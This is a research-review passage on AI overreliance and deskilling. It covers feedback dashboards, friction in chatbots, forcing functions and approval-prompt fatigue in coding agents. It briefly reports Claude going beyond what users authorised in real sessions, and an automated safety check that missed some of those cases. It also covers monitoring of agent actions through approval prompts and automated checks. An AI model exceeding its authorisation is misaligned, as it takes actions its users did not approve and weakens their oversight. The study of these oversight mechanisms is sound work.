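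Participants called the reports accurate, and some asked for tools to help them change their habits. Fang and colleagues didn't follow up to see whether participants' habits changed. A study testing whether feedback changes behaviour would need to give it to some people and not to others.

### Nine notes about fractions

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing people how much they rely on AI changes how they use it. The study ran in August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK, who practised fraction arithmetic on ten problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Most had an AI assistant during practice, which explained the method by default and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked. These participants knew the assistant wouldn't be available in the test.

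The experiment compared two ways of discouraging people from asking for full answers. One was metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. After each practice problem, participants read a short note that a language model had written from the record of their chats. It described what they had asked the assistant for, explained how that affected the practice they got, and raised a point to consider about their own understanding. A bar showed how the work had been divided, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The model's instructions strictly forbade praise, blame or advice to use the assistant less, because participants might then have cut back just to please the researchers.

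The other method was to reward participants with points, which had no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | n/a | 65% |
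| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and reward | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Across the four groups with AI, feedback reduced requests for full answers by about 5 percentage points and raised test scores by about 5 percentage points. That is roughly one fewer full answer for every two people over nine practice problems (excluding the first, before anyone had seen feedback), and about one more correct test answer for every three people. The reward reduced overall use of the assistant, including for useful hints, and there was no sign that it improved test scores.

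Feedback hardly affected whether people ever asked for a full answer. With feedback alone, 38% did so at least once, compared with 39% with neither feedback nor reward. But people who received feedback were less likely to ask repeatedly. After asking for one full answer, they asked for the next one too in 56% of cases, compared with 70% without feedback. This exploratory finding is encouraging for stepwise delegation, where the problem is repetition.

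The main results are less certain than they appear from the averages. The researchers had planned to test only for an improvement, which is an easier test to pass than one for a change in either direction. The data are consistent with anything from no gain or a tiny loss in test scores to a gain of almost 11 points. The effect on requests is somewhat more certain, with a plausible range of about 1 to 9 points.

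It is also unclear why the notes worked. People who received them became no better at predicting their own test scores, so they may not have gained a more accurate view of their abilities. Each note interrupted the session, and participants had to confirm that they had read it. No group saw an unrelated screen of the same length, so the interruption may account for part of the effect.

The setting also favoured feedback. Participants were trying to learn a skill, expected a test within minutes, and received a note after every problem. The owner is trying to run a firm, and only an outage, which may never come, would test her. Participants who had only the AI scored about as well as those without it, so there was little harm for the feedback to prevent. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues measured performance straight after practice and don't know whether the gain lasts.

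They do suggest, but haven't tested, a message much closer to what the owner needs. An assistant might tell a student that it has solved five problems of the same type for them that week, and name the step they have stopped practising. This message would count problems across days, not just within one session.

### A bar that goes up and down

Feedback can also appear while people work. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) first measured how much an AI suggestion influences people's writing when they don't simply copy it. They asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks, one with a suggestion and one without. They then compared each text with the AI's suggestion for that task, whether or not the writer had seen it.

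Texts by people who had seen the suggestion were slightly closer to it. The overlap in vocabulary rose from 0.093 to 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the match in emotional tone from 0.040 to 0.092. Most of the effect came from a task in which the AI supplied a complete answer. In the other task, the AI supplied an outline, and only the match in tone clearly increased. Of the 37 writers who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and 10 mentioned its wording.

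Welzel and Vincent then built a text editor with a side panel that shows, as a person types, how similar the draft is to any AI output they have pasted in. Only four students tried it, and there was no comparison group, so the test can't show whether the panel changes how people write. The students did respond to the same display in different ways. One tried to lower the similarity bars. Another had expected a higher reading and was reassured. A third concluded that they "could rely more on" the AI's suggestion.

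That reaction makes sense, because a reading of 30% with no explanation looks like permission to use the other 70%. The owner could react the same way if the AI told her it handles 40% of the firm's decisions, particularly if she had guessed 60%. Accurate information can correct an exaggerated fear, as with the healthy people who were too gloomy about illness. That is a success if the aim is to inform her, but a company that promised to reduce dependence would have to report it as a failure.

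The student who pushed the bars down illustrates a different problem, which is that people can improve a measure of their reliance without relying on AI any less. A writer can lower a similarity score by rewording the AI's argument without thinking any harder about it. If the owner sees a count of the prices she has changed, she could raise the count by adding 10 cents to a few valves every Friday.

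### Conversations that people liked

People who receive feedback about their reliance on AI are often content with how things are going. The best evidence on this is Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest for possible distortion of the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, on four levels from none to severe. In a check, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

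They also rated how much users seemed to depend on the AI. In severe cases, people said they couldn't get through the day without it, or asked whether to shower or eat first. Anthropic gives approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
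| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

The first three rows show potential for harm. Signs that harm had happened were rarer, appearing in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for beliefs and 1 in 5,600 for actions. Sharma and colleagues regard these as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never come back to tell the AI.

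The rates are per conversation, and the share of people affected can be very different. Participants in *AI-Wrapped* had an average of 591 conversations in the year. If severe distortions of belief were spread evenly, more than a third of users that active would have at least one such conversation a year. In reality, some people probably have many and most have none. A study that looks at each conversation separately can't show this, and would also miss the owner, whose November request looks worrying only beside the earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

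For anyone designing a warning, how users rated the riskier conversations matters more than how often those conversations occurred. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the riskier ones received above-average approval for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average only where there were signs that users had acted on the AI's words or judgments against their own values, often with regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably.

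People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, these results suggest that a warning will often interrupt someone who is enjoying the conversation. If a company judges its warnings by immediate ratings, it will probably drop the ones that reach the people who need them. It would learn more by asking the same users three months later whether they were glad they got the warning.

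Ordinary training may not teach an AI to give such warnings either. Companies train assistants partly with preference models, which predict which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers, then used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked without the model.

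High ratings don't prove that users are making a mistake, since some may want to defer to an AI. That is a good reason to show the owner the figures without telling her that she relies on AI too much, and to let her choose beforehand when she will see them. A summary she has requested for the first Monday of each quarter is less likely to annoy her than one that appears when she is trying to send a quote.

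### Why most disclosures fail

Lawmakers have relied on disclosure for decades, in loan documents, medical consent forms and privacy notices. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that it rarely achieves its purpose because people don't read the documents, struggle to understand them when they do, and often can't use what they understand to make a better decision. They argue that simpler wording doesn't solve this, partly because each notice is only one of the many that people are asked to read.

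George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman (2014), in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything*, also stress people's limited attention, but they are more hopeful. Disclosure can work even if consumers ignore it, because companies that have to publish something embarrassing may prefer to fix it. It can also backfire, because advisers who have admitted to a conflict of interest may feel free to give more biased advice. An AI company could similarly publish usage statistics and decide it had done enough.

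Earlier evidence mostly suggests that notices and nudges have little effect, although feedback about a person's own behaviour has done a little better. The letters about household energy use cut consumption by about 2%, and the fuller slot-machine message led about one more player in 140 to stop. The 5-point effect in the fractions experiment is good by that standard, and it is what one would hope for from feedback that is personal, brief and on screen just before the next decision.

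The best-known tool so far for showing people how they use AI is a dashboard that Anthropic launched as a trial in July 2026. It summarises the topics, times of use and kinds of task in up to a year of a person's chats with Claude (*Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude*, 2026). It also sometimes asks questions, such as what users want to keep doing themselves even if Claude would be faster. Users can set quiet hours and break reminders, and can dismiss both.

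At launch, Claude's Reflect dashboard didn't show how much time users spent on Claude. An Anthropic employee told Engadget, in *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, that this was partly because the company hadn't been tracking a number its product team "didn't want to maximize". The company planned to add time spent later.

The question about what to keep doing is a good one for the owner, but she would have to open the settings to find it, and she has no reason to do that when she hands Claude the work of dealing with her suppliers. The first version of the dashboard also left out conversations in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing longer tasks to Claude, so it would have missed much of the work that someone like her delegates. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on whether the dashboard changes how people use Claude. The Next Web's *Claude can now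 tell you that you use Claude too much* reports that some critics suspect it could increase reliance, because a list of everything Claude does for someone also gives them reasons to keep using it.

Anthropic could find out by showing the dashboard to a random half of new users and checking months later what each half still does without Claude.

### Who else might read the record?

The AI can tell the owner about a year of small steps only if it remembers them. Anthropic's dashboard works only for people who have switched on Claude's memory. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) points out that chatbots raise the same questions about healthy use as social media did, but with more intimate data.

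More precise measures are more intrusive. To calculate the offloading score, Padmakumar and colleagues recorded every keystroke and mouse action and took screenshots. A freelancer might accept that for a paid afternoon, but few people would for a year. Fang and colleagues removed names and other identifying details, let participants delete whatever they liked, and kept none of the chats, but people still worried about being judged. Some were also surprised at how much they had told the AI.

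Privacy rules make it harder to monitor whether people are becoming dependent on AI. Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations because privacy restrictions prevented them from following users over time, and ordinary Claude chats are stored only for a limited period. Deleting old conversations protects users, but it also removes evidence that they have gradually stopped doing something themselves.

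A record of dependence is sensitive even if it contains no secrets, because it shows how badly someone would cope without the product. A provider could use it to identify customers who would accept a price rise, and a supplier could use it to see that the owner no longer knows what a valve should cost. In a larger firm, managers might read it as a list of employees they could replace. Anthropic promises that the information in its dashboard stays there and serves no other purpose, but not holding the data would be a stronger protection than this promise.

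For the owner, the AI would only need to store a short tally for each kind of work: how many jobs it did, how many she opened, how many she changed, and when she last did one alone. It could then delete the messages and still write the good disclosure about her prices. The AI could keep the tally on her computer, where she could correct or erase it. A tally wouldn't work for someone who depends on an AI emotionally, because the signs of dependence are in what they write, and the AI would have to keep or reread their most private conversations to notice them.

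## Do obstacles inside an AI conversation reduce overreliance?

The owner has to get past an obstacle inside the conversation to reach the AI's answer, so she can't ignore it as she can a tally of past work. Researchers have mostly tested such obstacles as a way to reduce overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output or delegating where delegation is undesirable. Nearly all the experiments concern wrong output, whereas the owner's problem is delegation.

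### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes people think for themselves before they accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to work through a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right three times in four.

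Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table gives the share of answers in which participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| AI advice behind an obstacle | 57% | 27% |

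When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they met an obstacle. The obstacles prevented some mistakes, but people still did much better on those questions without AI. Across all the questions, the obstacles made no real difference to accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, the obstacles reduced correct answers from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points to the same trade-off, and suggests treating this kind of obstacle, called a forcing function, as a change in the effort it takes to use the advice.

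None of the three obstacles did detectably better than the others. Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy mental effort with the rest. On questions where the AI was wrong, fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, though the second rise could be chance. Both groups got much better at spotting the right ingredient to remove, so the gap appeared only in the harder part of the task.

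### One more click

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, with a button that revealed a language model's answer. In one group, anyone who had beaten the model in a short quiz on a topic had to click a second button to see its answers on that topic. A message beside the second button compared the model's usual score with the participant's own.

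The group with the extra click asked for fewer AI answers, and its accuracy didn't measurably change. But it also asked for fewer in biology, where nobody had done well enough in the quiz to get the extra click. Collins and colleagues call this a spillover and suggest that people who learned the model was weak at mathematics may have assumed it was weak at biology too, or that the message made them more confident in general. Participants' estimates fit both explanations, since they rated the model lower and tended to rate themselves higher.

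Friction on one kind of request can also reduce other kinds, and this spillover can help or harm. If the AI reminds a business owner that she prices unusual jobs better than it does, she might also stop asking it about import rules, which she knows little about. But if she wants to do more of her own work, one reminder might be enough for several kinds of task. Spillovers also make the effect of friction harder to measure. If a company adds an extra click to some of its users' requests and compares them with the same users' other requests, it will underestimate the click's effect, because both kinds fall. It needs a separate group of users who never see the click.

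The experiment can't separate the effect of the click from the effect of the message. Telling someone that she knows more than the AI gives her a good reason to skip its answer, which a bare "Are you sure?" does not. The experiment also can't show who needed the help, since some participants said they had clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

### Six awkward chatbots

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Helen Chen and Katy Gero, August 2026) tested obstacles that change the conversation itself, instead of only requiring a click to confirm what the user wants. In the study, 24 people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six deliberately awkward chatbots.

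The six obstacles work in three ways. They require users to supply more of their own words or ideas, make the chatbot's text harder to read or reuse, or change what the chatbot gives them. Participants rated their sense of owning each paragraph from 1 to 5, and paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.

| Mechanism | Obstacle | Rise in ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting a contribution | Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are at most about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
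| Eliciting a contribution | Users draft their own answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
| Restricting access | Users hold down four keys to read the reply | 1.00 |
| Restricting access | The reply disappears after 15 seconds until users reopen it | 1.21 |
| Reshaping the output | The chatbot gives one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Reshaping the output | The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 |

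All six obstacles increased workload and made people slower than they were with the ordinary chatbot. People took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the 20-word minimum. On average, all six obstacles also took longer than writing with no AI, so a person in a hurry would do better to write without the chatbot.

The effects on memory were more selective. When Chen and Gero later asked participants to reproduce what they had written, those who had used the ordinary chatbot averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for those who had written alone. Participants whose chatbot only asked questions averaged about 0.78. Four other obstacles also improved recall, but drafting an answer first didn't reliably do so, possibly because the chatbot could still give people a finished paragraph to copy once they had contributed an idea. In a separate test, participants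 had to pick out their own exact sentence from similar ones. Only the one-sentence and questions-only chatbots improved scores, and both had left people to put the answer together themselves.

Chen and Gero also considered imposing a long wait before showing each reply, but they dropped the idea. A long lockout makes sense in a distracting app that people want to leave. A chat consists of many short exchanges, and they thought a long wait in each would feel like a punishment and wouldn't get people more involved in the work.

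Participants soon adapted to the obstacles. When replies were limited to one sentence, they delegated in steps, asking for a thesis, then a claim, then some evidence, and sent about six prompts per paragraph instead of two. One participant got past the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier.

Whether an obstacle helped also depended on what the person was doing. Questions were useful to people still forming an argument, but they annoyed a participant who had already chosen a position and wanted evidence for it. Many participants imagined a chatbot that could switch between questions and direct help. For example, "What do you think this should sell for?" is a good question while the owner is learning to price a new range of ovens, but a nuisance once she has set the price and wants the quote laid out neatly.

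None of this measures overreliance directly, because Chen and Gero didn't plant errors in the replies. The results show that obstacles can keep people more involved in a paragraph of 50 to 80 words, but the work takes considerably longer.

### A slow answer can look like a better one

A short delay is the easiest obstacle to build. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (April 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a chatbot for writing and advice tasks. The chatbot began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the length of the delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text.

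Longer delays made the AI's replies seem more thoughtful. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies about 6.1 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 5.8 among people who waited 2 seconds, although the same model wrote them all. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time themselves, for example to plan their next question.

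The experiment didn't test whether people accepted more wrong answers after a longer wait, and their ratings of trust didn't reliably change. Still, a pause meant to make people more careful could make them more impressed. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment carried a similar risk, because participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image. An AI that pauses to give the owner time to think should say that this is the reason for the pause.

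Someone who is made to wait also needs something to think about. In Imas and colleagues' experiments, an hour's wait helped only people who already knew their options. Participants in the meal study could look at the picture during their 30-second wait, but someone waiting for a chatbot to draft an email has only her own request to look at.

### Questions about a plan

AI systems often show the user a plan before a long job, and approving a plan is closer to delegation than accepting a single answer. In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues published a test of forcing functions in which 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error.

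One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group clicked "Proceed".

People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance the most. But neither group differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the assumptions question may have helped a little, the what-if question may have done some harm, or both.

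The assumptions group judged the plans most accurately in the raw figures, but in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its odds of an accurate judgment were less than half those of the control group. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks people found harder, so it may have counted wrong judgments as right ones. If it did, the assumptions question was better than no question. The published results don't settle whether either question helps.

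Participants found the two questions most helpful together, but the group that got both didn't catch detectably more errors than the others. So users' opinions are a poor way to choose between such questions.

The assumptions question would suit the owner in November, because she knows enough about the trade to object to what the AI assumes. Its plan for choosing suppliers might assume that price matters more than delivery time, or that a firm will stay reliable after one good month. After two years without dealing with suppliers, she might read the same plan and find nothing wrong with it.

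### When thinking harder doesn't help

Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, tested three cognitive forcing interventions with 373 participants who judged whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. None of them reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations on those judgments. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that the interventions failed particularly among people who tend not to enjoy mental effort, which fits the weaker results for such people in the meal experiment.

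The difference between the two tasks may also matter. An obstacle gets people to think, but they still need some way to discover that the advice is wrong. People judging a picture of a meal can look again and see the rice that the AI missed, but those thinking again about a patient have no such check and may just find more reasons to agree with the AI.

Changing the advice itself might work better in such cases. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to a mental-health emergency. Their decisions showed no bias when they had no AI advice. With recommendations from a biased AI, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a description of the case and made no recommendation,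 their decisions stayed unbiased. For the owner, the equivalent would be an AI that reports a supplier's two late deliveries without recommending that she drop the supplier.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that checks a chat for manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a particular brand, and tested it on 150 people who were planning an imaginary trip and a work presentation. Without the tool, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A short warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When the tool also asked participants to write a reply, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't reliably different from either of the other figures.

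Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore found no sign that making people respond added anything to a well-timed warning. An 18-point effect is large for a nudge, but each group had only 30 people, and participants didn't have to stay in the hotel they chose.

Other light designs have had similar results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which an incomplete explanation made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* describes a writing task in which a tool highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI text. A medium amount of highlighting got employees to check the text more closely without slowing them down much. Both designs direct people's attention to something they can check, which a delay or an extra click doesn't do.

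### "Is this a good time for a break?"

The best-known obstacle in a real product is the break reminder that ChatGPT has shown during long sessions since August 2025. The version pictured in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says users have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. They can choose "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". The announcement gives no figures on how many people stop.

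Two American states require periodic notices from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires that users be told at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

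The slot-machine messages are probably the closest field evidence for what to expect, and even the more effective one stopped fewer than 2% of players. Chatbot users aren't trying to win back money, so more of them may be willing to stop. Companies could check whether more conversations end just after the three-hour notice than just before it. They would also need a comparison group to find out whether people came back an hour later.

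One problem with the notices is that most users of a companion chatbot already know it isn't human, and that may include someone who talks to it every night because she is lonely. The three-hour interval also misses anyone who talks for two hours every evening.

Time spent in the app is the wrong measure of the owner's reliance. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that its agent can book appointments or summarise an inbox while the user is away from the app. The owner needs to chat less as she hands over more of her firm. By December the AI might run most of the business while she spends ten minutes a day with it and never sees a break reminder.

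### From one answer to a whole area of work

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less and tested people on one answer, paragraph or plan at a time. They therefore provide some evidence about whether the owner will catch a wrong price, but much less about whether she should hand over pricing.

Forcing functions seem to help most when the AI is often wrong. In the meal experiment, they raised the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same for a better AI, forcing functions would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If it was wrong 5% of the time, they would lower accuracy by almost four points. These numbers are rough, and the 5-point loss could be partly chance, but a designer who cares only about accuracy has less reason to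 use forcing functions as AI systems improve.

Dependence doesn't shrink in the same way, since people are more inclined to hand work to an AI that is usually right. An obstacle might therefore be worth having even if it makes today's answers slightly worse, as long as it keeps the person able to do the work. The memory results are weak evidence that some obstacles could do this, because remembering a paragraph for half an hour is very different from still being able to price a valve next year.

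Participants could accept or reject an answer, or ask for less help, but unlike the owner, they also couldn't tell the AI to handle all such questions from then on. Once the owner does that, there is no conversation to put an obstacle in. Approval prompts can still interrupt an agent while it works, but a question about how she would price the job won't appear if she never asks for the price.

Obstacles could even lead her to delegate more to the AI. If she asks the AI about 40 quotes a week and each obstacle takes three minutes, she spends two hours a week on obstacles, which she could get back by letting the AI set the prices without asking her. None of these experiments tested for this, but it follows from the assumption that people will look for ways to face obstacles less often.

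It makes more sense to put the obstacle at the handover. Even a twenty-minute delay is reasonable for a decision that may stand for two years, and she can't avoid it by delegating more, since that triggers it. Before taking over the choice of suppliers, the AI could ask questions, as the question-only chatbot did: how she chooses suppliers now, which ones she would never use again, and why she last changed. She would have to put what she knows into words before she forgets it, and she could keep the answers in case she wants the job back.

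## Why do repeated approval requests lose their effect?

The owner would see a question at the handover only a few times a year. Many AI agents ask much more often because they request approval for individual actions. If her AI had to ask before sending each of 40 quotes a week, she would see about 2,000 requests a year, nearly all for prices she would have accepted anyway. Within a few months she would probably be approving them without reading them.

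### How a warning wears out

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a mental shortcut. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. If a later warning looks much the same, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the new warning. In an earlier experiment that the paper reviews, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

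Alarm fatigue is a related problem, best known from hospitals, where monitors sound so often for no good reason that staff respond slowly or not at all. Habituation is automatic, but ignoring alarms can also be a sensible decision. If one approval request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds, a careful user spends nearly three hours reading for every danger she catches. That isn't worth it if the usual damage takes an hour to repair.

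Warnings can lose their effect even when they are fairly rare. Vance and colleagues had 102 students try out apps on their own phones for three weeks. Before each download, the students saw the permissions the app requested. They had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and they had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, but the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64%, even though they still rated the four permissions as very worrying afterwards.

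People don't ignore every warning, though. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked past 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites. For warnings about connections the browser couldn't verify, the figure was 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

Several things could explain the differences. Nearly all the malicious-site warnings were correct, while many connection warnings were false alarms. Chrome also repeated its connection warning on every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered that a user had accepted a site. Effort may have mattered too, since bypassing the connection warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. But Chrome users bypassed the malicious-site warning more often than Firefox users, even though it took them two clicks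 instead of one, so requiring an extra click evidently doesn't always make people think more.

### Approving 97% of requests

By default, Claude Code users had to approve many of the agent's commands and file changes one at a time. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

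Anthropic was justifying a product change that would have an automated check, instead of the user, review actions in new sessions on several of its paid plans. The company therefore had an interest in showing that human approval worked badly. The 97% figure doesn't show that by itself, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 commands in 100 if that many were harmless and useful.

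The figure for plans is also ambiguous. A user may reject a plan because she spotted a mistake, but she may also prefer another approach or have thought of something to add. People who look at plans may already be more interested in reviewing the work. The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people have more to say about plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors.

Better evidence of fatigue comes from what users did to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn prompts off because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it examined.

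These users got past an obstacle by giving the agent more authority. A "don't ask again" button makes this especially easy, because a user can turn one approval into a standing permission while thinking only about the task at hand.

Users' own accounts also suggest fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that people save their attention for requests that look unusual.

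### One dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

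The published totals imply this breakdown:

| Who blocked the command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers therefore caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so their review added little to the check.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been those who clicked faster to begin with.

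The early figure matters more for design. If about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command near the start, repetition within the session can't be the main reason. They may have learned long before the study that permission prompts are usually harmless. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most agents in use show a raw command on a single line, so testers may also have struggled to judge the text. Showing such prompts less often wouldn't make them easier to understand.

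The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. Someone protecting her own firm's records would probably be more careful. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These sessions are closer to ordinary use, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

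The automated check makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which it missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

For most users, the check is probably better than clicking through prompts, at least for catching destructive commands. But it wouldn't do much about the owner's dependence. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it would have no reason to flag a sensible $300 order for valves. The same kind of check could protect her from a disastrous order and still approve every step that leads to her no longer knowing her suppliers.

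### Less vigilance or better supervision?

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, the share of Claude Code sessions in which people approved everything automatically rose from about 20% for new users to over 40% for those with 750 sessions behind them. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to 9%. (A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work by Claude.)

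Anthropic interprets this as experienced users shifting from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, because someone who approves every command has less reason to interrupt than someone who lets the agent run and has to interrupt to correct it.

Experienced users may instead have become less vigilant. The Decoder emphasises that they give Claude Code much more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also acknowledges that everyone starts with manual approval by default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the product to their taste. The data also cover only people who signed up after mid-September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was using Claude Code about five times a day, and such heavy users may have differed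 from other users from the start.

Users' reasons for interrupting also weaken the case for monitoring. Across Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they had enough help. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupted to add context or correct something in only about 3% of turns.

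Interruptions can't settle the question because they don't show how many mistakes users missed, which an experiment with planted mistakes can measure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent. Some of the agent's code was wrong but passed the basic checks that participants had to run. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%.

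Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. This makes the optimistic reading less reassuring for stepwise delegation, because once the owner stops setting prices, she will gain experience with the AI but lose the skill she needs to supervise it.

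### How it feels to stop checking

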